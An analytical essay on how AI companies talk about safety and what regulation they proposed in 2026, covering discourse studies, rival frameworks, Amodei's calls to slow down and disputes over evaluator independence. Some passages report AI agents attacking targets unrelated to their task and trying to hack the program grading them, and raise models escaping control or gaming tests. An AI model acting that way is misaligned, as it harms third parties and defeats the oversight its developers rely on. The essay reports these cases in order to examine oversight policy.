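In *What is Safety?*, one of the first close studies of this language, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They chose the three companies using chatbot market-share data. They left out Microsoft, which wrote mostly for business customers, and Perplexity, which they regarded as a search engine.

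They searched each company's website for seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They took the top 25 results for each of the three companies and say they then removed duplicates, marketing and texts by outsiders. The collection still has 75 texts, so they presumably replaced whatever they removed. They finished it in July 2025, and it contains 38 updates (such as announcements of new policies or committees), 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research pages.

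De and colleagues used discourse analysis, coding the documents first for topics, such as "Developer Responsibility", and then for style of argument, such as "Metaphors". They then compared the documents and looked for omissions. Two of them independently coded small random samples to refine the list of codes, and one then coded everything. They report no figure for how often the two coders agreed.

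Their main conclusion is that the companies invite everybody to help with safety but keep the power to set priorities. They describe the companies' language in more detail than its effects on policy, but it is usually easy to see which remedies that language would favour.

### How the language works

The companies spread responsibility widely. Google called responsible AI "a collective effort" involving researchers, developers, users, governments and citizens. Users, for example, have to avoid the uses Google prohibits and not trust a system too much. De and colleagues distinguish this kind of responsibility from accountability, the obligation to answer for harm that has happened. The companies wrote at length about responsibility but rarely said who would face consequences after harm occurred.

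If everyone shares the duty to prevent harm from AI, it seems natural for companies to test, users to report problems and governments to offer guidance. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for damage its product causes even if it was not careless, then starts to look unfair, because one party pays for what everyone was supposed to prevent. Google made this argument openly when it advised governments to be cautious about liability, warning that the wrong rules "might place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety".

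The companies also present internal bodies as a form of governance. In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to make "recommendations on critical safety and security decisions". Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and it consulted a retired army general. Once a company has such a committee and a written safety policy, an audit of whether it follows the policy seems the sensible next step, and a regulator who could overrule the company seems unnecessary. Internal bodies can have real power, as when OpenAI later removed Altman from the committee and let it delay releases. But a company can take away the powers it gives its own committee, and it could not take away a regulator's.

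In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that regulation should be "as surgical as possible", which suggests removing a specific problem without damaging anything else. That description fits rules that make a few companies publish their safety policies and test results, because they prohibit nothing, but it doesn't fit a ban on new models until somebody proves them safe. De and colleagues treat the word "surgical" as part of an effort to limit outside oversight. In its article, however, Anthropic also urged governments to act promptly, and said it wanted precise rules because it feared that people would come to associate necessary safety rules with burdensome or illogical ones.

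Technical expertise is another source of authority. OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address the effects of artificial general intelligence on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. This argument makes building advanced AI a condition of making it safe. Tests designed by the builders then look well informed, and a developer that refuses to build or release a powerful model seems to be throwing away its influence.

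The companies describe safety as a process that never ends. OpenAI says it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, but adds that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so it releases systems gradually and improves them as people use them. On a current policy page, Google similarly says that responsible deployment "is not a single event". This description makes monitoring and regular safety reports seem like natural solutions. It also makes it seem unreasonable to hold a model back until somebody has shown it to be safe, because nobody could show that before the public had used it. De and colleagues add that describing safety this way gives the companies leeway when something goes wrong. The incidents of July 2026 weaken the argument for learning through release, because they happened during tests.

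AI companies compare AI with other dangerous industries. Anthropic likened its evaluations to the monitoring of nuclear power stations and pointed out that "new aircraft undergo extensive flight tests". Google suggested that developers could document their safety checks as airlines document maintenance. Such comparisons make testing look like a normal part of running a risky but useful industry. They also suggest that the industry should continue, since few people call for an end to flying after a plane crash.

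But the comparisons with aviation and nuclear power support much stronger remedies than testing. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft, and nuclear regulators can refuse a licence. Strict liability is also common in the nuclear industry. In many countries, a plant's operator has to pay for an accident even if it was not at fault, although the law usually caps the amount.

### How strong is the evidence?

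De and colleagues had no comparison group, so they cannot show that this language is unique to companies, and others clearly use some of it. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who do not sell AI models, also want officials to keep revising the rules as they learn. Josh Marshall, who distrusts much of the industry, compared AI with munitions and nuclear power. A regulator's website might well say that safety is everybody's responsibility. The claim that only those who build the technology can guide it is more distinctive, because campaigners don't build it and so can hardly make that claim.

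De and colleagues searched for "responsibility" and "accountability" when collecting documents, so it is not surprising that these themes were prominent in what they found. The Google document they quote most is a 2019 white paper, published almost four years before ChatGPT. Google's warning about liability and its claim that self-regulation and co-regulation work best in the vast majority of cases both come from that paper, so they are poor evidence of what Google thinks now.

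Company websites also show only what a company wants the public to read. Letters to legislators may be blunter, and executives sometimes publish important statements elsewhere. De and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only public texts from three companies, and they suggest surveys or experiments to find out how audiences respond.

Some of De and colleagues' interpretations would be hard to disprove. In the 2019 paper, Google conceded that certain uses of AI could change society so much that leaving the standards to companies would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues conclude that by treating these cases as exceptional, Google reinforced its authority over everything else. That may be so, but they would presumably also have counted a flat rejection of outside rules as a claim to authority. A company's requests to legislators about its own regulation are a better test than whether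 it sounds cooperative.

The companies' claim to expertise is also partly true. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line review of an OpenAI proposal with the same title, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology accepts that the companies have most of the relevant expertise. But Khan points out that governments have things companies lack, such as classified intelligence and experts on biological and nuclear weapons. Governments could also acquire access to models and hire people who know how to test them, so some of the companies' advantage depends on who currently has access.

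### What the companies asked for in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. The language of the 75 documents makes this request look unreasonable.

He also explained why Anthropic had not asked for this earlier. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary policy, which is much easier to change than a law. The company therefore supported transparency first, so that disclosures could provide evidence for better rules. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that required such disclosures.

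By June 2026 Amodei believed the evidence now existed. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he said had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He wanted compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Anthropic had once used aviation to explain why it tested its own models, but Amodei was now using it to explain why someone else should be able to stop them. He added that later systems might resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need even stricter rules.

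The legal proposal that accompanied the essay, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), is more hesitant about the power to block models. It offers a range of "possible approaches" and says governments could start with something lighter. It does firmly recommend risk reports every six months, outside evaluators and fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

One optional safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report, a biased evaluator or a finding of significant danger by the company or its evaluator. It could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. The FAA, by contrast, must certify a new airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. Anthropic wants such limits partly to stop officials from favouring or punishing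 particular companies. That concern is reasonable, but an agency that disagreed with a lenient evaluator would need another ground for acting.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days earlier, also asked for compulsory testing before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would examine the most capable models but could only recommend changes. A company could still release its model if it published the findings and its response, or if CAISI missed the deadline.

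Khan says this makes "mandatory" closer to "advisory", and that the rule would restrain companies least when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it is overloaded, but acknowledges a legitimate liberal case against letting a single government censor decide every release.

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), said in July that CAISI could help prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward" (*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Under OpenAI's plan, however, CAISI would have no power to prevent a release. OpenAI does want companies to remain liable for severe harm, but Khan objects that the plan devotes a single principle to liability and does not say how careful a company must be or who could sue.

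Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed an industry-funded regulator supervised by a federal agency. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, and would weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". At first, auditors would check each year whether a company had followed its own safety policy. The company could respond to problems before the auditors finished their report, which would go confidentially to the regulator. Walker (2026) called the audits "voluntary" in Google's summary of the proposal, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

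The three proposals differ most on who could stop a release and what would happen to state laws.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Outside evaluators, possibly a government agency later | CAISI, with private audits and assessments | Private auditors, who at first check procedures |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, in a form that lawmakers would choose | No | None spelled out |
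| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research that worsens these | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, AI that speeds up AI development | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks |
| Liability | Compliance gives no immunity | No blanket exemption for severe harm | Not addressed for the most capable models |
| State laws | Stay in force unless a federal law is at least as strong | Give way to federal law on frontier safety | Federal government takes the lead on national security |

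Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further than Google's paper in July. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that he wanted companies to share new models with a standards body 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the idea.

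Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the three leaders' ideas to existing institutions. Amodei wanted an equivalent of the FAA, and Hassabis wanted a version of FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator. Altman had proposed an American-led international forum, which Axios likens to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). All three comparisons sound responsible, but they imply very different powers. The FAA can ground a plane, FINRA relies on the firms it regulates for funding, and the IAEA can inspect a nuclear plant but cannot close it.

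### Does the critique still fit?

The critique by De and colleagues fits Google's white paper fairly well. Google wants a regulator with industry representatives on its board, and audits that examine companies' own procedures and keep the results confidential. The critique partly fits OpenAI's blueprint, which asks for compulsory tests but leaves the final decision with the developer.

It fits Anthropic's position less well. Anthropic now says that "self-assessment is not enough" and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from being sued. In 2024 it used the word "surgical" when it wanted to limit what regulators could do to companies. By 2026 it also wanted to limit what Congress could do to the states, and in its summary of the framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it applies the word to preemption, the replacement of state laws by a federal one.

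AI companies that all say they support regulation can still oppose each other over an actual bill. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI objected to the AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill, suggested annual outside audits like those in Illinois, and warned against "fragmented oversight".

A request for binding rules is better evidence of a company's intentions than a promise to be careful, but it can still serve the company's interests. Khan calls compulsory tests and audits a possible "tollbooth" for start-ups. Anthropic's version would avoid most of that problem because it would cover only companies that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The burden would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. The dispute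 over Amodei's motives grew after his essays of September and November 2026. What the companies spend on lobbying and elections may reveal more than their white papers do.

Part of the critique still applies even if the companies are sincere, because they still choose which harms deserve new institutions. Khan calls OpenAI's decision to define safety as preventing catastrophes the most consequential framing choice in its proposal. The definition is defensible because catastrophes are the worst outcomes, but it is also convenient because it leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which most existing AI regulation addresses.

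Gondwe (2026) makes a similar argument about Google in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. Google wants existing laws to deal with everyday AI, but those laws mostly depend on identifying a particular act, an injured person and an institution to blame. Gondwe's example is a local newspaper that loses readers and advertising because chatbots summarise its reporting. There may be no clear case of copying, so existing law may offer the newspaper little help. Anthropic would at least leave states free to make their own rules about such harms, or to adopt strict liability.

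The companies would also help decide how to measure the dangers. There is no accepted test for loss of control or for how far AI is speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). OpenAI wants CAISI to work with the companies and other experts on methods for measuring that speed-up, using data the companies supply. Khan writes that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous". Under such a law, a company could accept a binding limit and still have a large say in where that limit is set.

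Industry practice already seems to shape the law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Corporate influence may explain this, though legislators may also have preferred rules they knew companies could follow.

Khan and Gondwe think that governments can use the companies' knowledge without giving them control. Khan wants test methods to be published and independently checked, with a public body having the final say over them. Gondwe would give a regulator like Google's a board with a public-interest majority, funding fixed by law and public summaries of its audits. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly advised G7 leaders to accept AI companies' offer to share oversight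 with them, on condition that civil society took part and the standards were enforceable.

Anthropic has itself proposed some protections of this kind, including a common fund to pay evaluators and random assignment of highly rated evaluators to companies. These would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient evaluator, but they would not help people who object to a system even when it works as intended. None of the three companies proposed a way for the people a system affects to refuse it.

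## Why was an AI company's call for a slowdown both endorsed and distrusted?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI companies, including his own, had to slow down. The heads of rival companies welcomed the idea within days. But several critics who shared his worry, some of whom wanted a much longer slowdown, did not think he should be the one to design it.

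### From a resignation to a delayed training run

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving the company, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reported that the announcement had 104 million views by the next day.

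Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, then replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His reply made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two other reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of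 such agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Embedded evaluators: each leading company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
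2. Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. He thought the pause many scientists had demanded in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared research on the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he wrote, "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

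Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the idea of a slowdown, and Elon Musk also responded favourably. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, from 16 September, pointed out that nobody had said which model would be delayed. That complaint was fair but slightly incomplete, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

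In any case, the endorsements did not show whether the executives were sincere. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' July statement from which Amodei took his phrase, had observed that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An executive who says that everybody should slow down together therefore gives up nothing until the others agree.

Amodei's plan also needed the government's support, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. He acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without it. Vice President JD Vance's remark, quoted in TechRadar's headline, could be used to argue for regulating the companies or for suspecting them. On 19 September President Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry". He said officials could use the "already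 existing Criminal and Civil Justice System" to look for bad behaviour.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. After finishing a much stronger model, they would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In June, Amodei had asked for a power to block releases, though Anthropic's accompanying legal proposal treated that power as one option among several.

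Anthropic also voluntarily delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment.

### How much slower?

The six-week delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Research at Anthropic continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Eli Lifland wrote the piece for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo started after leaving OpenAI. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

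The same group expects more from waiting periods, as do Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence.)

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run postponed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
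| 14-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

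Repeated 60-day waits add little total delay because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. None of these measures comes close to providing the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

The two sets of figures agree, but this is weak confirmation because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. The model simulates AI speeding up its own development, which has barely begun, and Lifland describes the uncertainty about the waiting periods as high. The estimates also measure only time, so six weeks of security work could be worth more than a three-day delay suggests if the company uses them well.

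Some readers took the figures as confirmation that Amodei was asking for too little. Lifland welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build the technology first.

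Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI industry to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14 days. Häggström wants the driver to stop.

### Advertising and regulatory capture

Other critics doubted that the warning was really about danger. In October, Alexander summarised the most common suspicions, which are that the companies are advertising or that they want regulatory capture. (A third, that they want to distract people from present harms, is a separate question.) On the advertising theory, warning that AI could kill everyone suggests to customers that it is capable enough to do office work. On the capture theory, the warning makes AI seem safe only in the hands of a few large,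 well-connected firms, which leads to laws that shut out everyone else.

The timing made such theories easy to believe. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public, had made a profit for two quarters in a row, and was beating OpenAI. A collective slowdown tends to keep the leader ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

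Alexander calls all these theories clearly false. One of his three replies is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey and names Hinton and Bengio as scientists with no tie to a major AI company. He is right about Bengio, a university professor, but wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023. Alexander could also have pointed out that Coxon's resignation would have been an odd way to advertise Anthropic, since Coxon called the company irresponsible.

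Independent agreement is good evidence that the companies did not invent the danger, but it does not explain why they talk about it so much. A firm that sells burglar alarms may quote accurate crime figures and still hope to frighten people into buying. The surveyed researchers' answers are also not an endorsement of Amodei's remedy, which he proposed two years later.

Alexander's evidence about the leaders' earlier views is harder to dismiss. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. He did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and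 ethics adviser. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. According to the *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

The early record goes back to 2013, eight years before Anthropic was founded, so it is very unlikely that Amodei is pretending to be afraid in order to raise the company's share price. The record is weaker evidence about why he changed his mind on slowing down. By his own account he saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and he called for pacing in 2026, when it was ahead. He says the models changed, which they did, but people can sincerely hold a belief for years and still find it easier to act on when it stops costing them money. The record also isn't evidence that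 other executives are sincere. Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says but denies that Altman or Musk do.

Finally, Alexander argues that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that tells the public its product might kill everyone invites lawsuits, hostile laws and resignations, and it has safer ways to advertise. This is his weakest reply, because companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and it also assumes that capture requires a plot.

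In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere campaigners and businesses that stand to profit can support the same regulation. Baptists in the American South wanted the law to stop shops selling alcohol on Sundays, and bootleggers gained from such laws because they had no legal competition that day. The Baptists could make the moral argument honestly while the bootleggers profited. In a 2023 essay about AI, Andreessen cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and company leaders as the bootleggers. Amodei may well be both. An honest company that asks for regulation will tend to recommend the practices it already follows, because it believes in them, and those are also the rules it can meet most cheaply.

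So capture is better judged by what the company asks for than by its motives. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two of Amodei's requests that do not fit the capture theory. Like Anthropic in June, Amodei wants states to have room to go further than federal law, and says that obeying that law should not protect a company from liability. A firm that simply wanted comfortable rules would have asked for the opposite of both. Mowshowitz agrees with both requests, although he considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate" and accuses the company of helping to drive the race.

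Of Amodei's proposals, the limits on speed come closest to capture, because they would partly preserve the companies' current ranking. Yet critics such as Lifland, who distrust the industry, want these limits to be much stricter, which would be odd if capture were Amodei's main aim.

### Is it a panic?

Michael Lind, an American political writer, compares the alarm to the response to the Covid-19 pandemic in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026), but he does not accuse Amodei of lying. He sees AI as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security, so he opposes sweeping new laws for AI in general. He would rely mainly on existing laws and regulators, with changes where needed.

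Lind is as sceptical of self-regulation as of a comprehensive new law. In an essay, the law professor Aram Gavoor proposes "soft law", meaning norms that an industry broadly accepts and the state does not enforce. Lind replies that most of Gavoor's success stories come from industries that can do the public little harm, such as video games.

For support, Lind cites Trump's post of 19 September and one by Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. She wrote that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books" and that officials could already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products. But Lind overstates how far the two agree. Khan wanted any new efforts to go ahead "alongside enforcing existing laws", which doesn't imply that existing laws are enough.

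The charge of panic has some merit. The incidents of summer 2026 did little damage, and Amodei extrapolated from them to a swarm that takes over the internet. A legislator who remembers emergency rules that outlasted their emergency may reasonably want more evidence before creating new powers. Lind's own remedy, however, fits those incidents poorly. Medical regulators can supervise diagnostic tools, and bank regulators can supervise programs that approve loans, but the models that broke into other organisations' systems were still being tested and served no sector's customers, so no sector's regulator was responsible for them.

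### A sincere warning from the wrong author

Karpf concedes most of what Alexander argues. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and is genuinely concerned, and he agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he argues that it is a mistake to let an industry shape the system that will regulate it, whatever its leaders intend.

Alexander's replies do not address this objection. A factory owner who warns his neighbours that his boiler might explode has done them a service, and they should take him more seriously if he was already saying so before he bought the factory. They still have no reason to let him choose the inspector. His honesty makes the warning more credible, but he still stands to lose from a bad report, which is why the legal principle that nobody should judge their own case applies to honest people too.

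Karpf adds two more specific complaints, which are less persuasive. He says that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei believes in letting the industry regulate itself. But in June Amodei had already written that the government should be able to block the release of a dangerous model, and the September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. Anthropic's positions on liability and state laws are also hard to describe as self-regulation.

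Karpf's main objection is also narrower than it may seem. Somebody has to draft the rules, and people who build AI know things that legislators do not. Amodei has every right to propose a law, as Lifland and Karpf have to criticise it. Lifland supports several of the principles on their merits, including the government's power to block a model. He expects that power to cause "many huge problems" but prefers it to trusting the companies. Amodei has no special claim, however, to have his draft adopted. In practice his draft could easily get special treatment anyway, because a busy legislator may start from the most detailed text available and keep its definitions.

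Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, took much the same position as Karpf, criticising Trump for thinking no regulation necessary but also warning against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. People who hold this view can support a slowdown and oppose Amodei's leadership of it without contradicting themselves, which helps explain why the same essay won both praise and suspicion. Karpf observes that readers who think of Amodei as the good man of AI will see the essay as responsible leadership, while those who think of him as a huckster will see it as more salesmanship.

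### Who should pay, appoint and punish the evaluators?

Embedded evaluators are the part of the plan that has progressed furthest, so the disagreement about them is more specific. There is a good technical case for the basic idea. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release, when a dangerous model may already have done harm inside the company. Much also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, which outsiders cannot see. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the July incidents support its reasoning because they happened before release.

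Amodei also wanted outsiders for a more personal reason. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a sentence that Brittney Ball (2026) highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR placed six people in Anthropic's offices.

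Anthropic says that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it examines and should not depend on it, but it pays its own evaluator, Accenture, directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the biggest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic conceded in its announcement that the money should come from a common fund or from the government, but said that neither source existed yet.

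METR refuses cash from AI companies, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that it accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also notes that METR recently received $10 million through a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

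In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these ties matter even if they never change a finding. He asks how people would react if BP and Shell's investors funded charities that in turn funded the companies' evaluators. His test of independence, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less, so even a scrupulously honest evaluator can fail it.

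One of Bak-Coleman's examples of evaluators and companies being too close is Page Hedley, who has since worked in philanthropy and now runs Guidelight, a member of a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum. Alexander uses the same adviser's memories to help show that Amodei was sincere. Both uses are fair, because the field is small and the people in it who care about the danger have also all worked for one another.

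Industry funding does not necessarily compromise a regulator's independence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the American agency that supervises national banks, is funded mostly by fees from those banks. The law requires the fees, so a bank that dislikes its examiner's report cannot withhold them. The common fund that Anthropic favours could work the same way if contributions were compulsory and someone other than the contributors decided how to spend them.

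Anthropic currently decides which evaluators to admit, and METR has, in Gyges' words, "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Gyges would want the government to impose oversight, and says Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sit among the employees, but Karpf points out that the government puts those supervisors there. He thinks embedded evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before both collapsed.

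The comparison is apt, but it undermines part of Karpf's argument, because a law that only required every AI company to have embedded evaluators would repeat the arrangement that failed at Enron. American law already required companies like Enron to have an outside audit. The audit failed partly because Enron was a valuable client of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which it also paid for consulting. In 2002, Congress responded by creating a new public overseer for auditors, restricting the other work they could sell to clients, and requiring independent directors to choose the auditor.

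Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be gentle. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's standard for independent evaluations cannot deal with this, and that it also overlooks pending job offers and donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Karpf thinks the job offers are almost inevitable. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects anyone who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the salary to apply for one eventually. Random assignment, which Anthropic proposed in June, would remove the incentive to please a company in order to be invited back. But the company's salaries would still be attractive, so evaluators would also need good pay or a period after each assignment when they could not join the company.

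An embedded evaluator can report what it finds, which may damage the company's reputation, but Karpf and Gyges consider this far too weak a punishment. Karpf says that monitoring fails without the threat of severe fines, and Gyges points out that bank supervisors can help send people to prison. In June, Amodei requested a power to block releases. In November, he moved closer to their position by extending that request to training and internal use. Gyges' accusation that the banking comparison was "a malicious lie" goes beyond the evidence, since Amodei presented the voluntary scheme as a first step and asked governments to require it elsewhere. But his critics are right that until such a law exists, the comparison makes the scheme look better than it is.

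Legal power would not be enough either. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but the Fed's own review concluded that the supervisors had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. Staff size would also matter. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and Anthropic has thousands.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has long worked on forecasting AI risk, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no standards comparable to the accounting rules and capital requirements that bank supervisors enforce. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may score well on tests only because training taught it to pass them. A government inspector would face the same difficulty as METR. Cotra proposes making the evidence public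 so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop.

The arrangement at Anthropic allows this only in part. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that the company could not veto METR's conclusions, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) stressed that it could demand that some sensitive findings be removed. Both descriptions were accurate, as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) soon showed. METR freely published its main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

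METR had the right to disclose this and did so prominently, which a captured evaluator might have avoided. Anthropic's reason is also plausible, because a company worried about a race should keep details of how to speed up AI research from its rivals. But outsiders still have to take METR's word for its conclusions. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusts its honesty cannot check its judgement.

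## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

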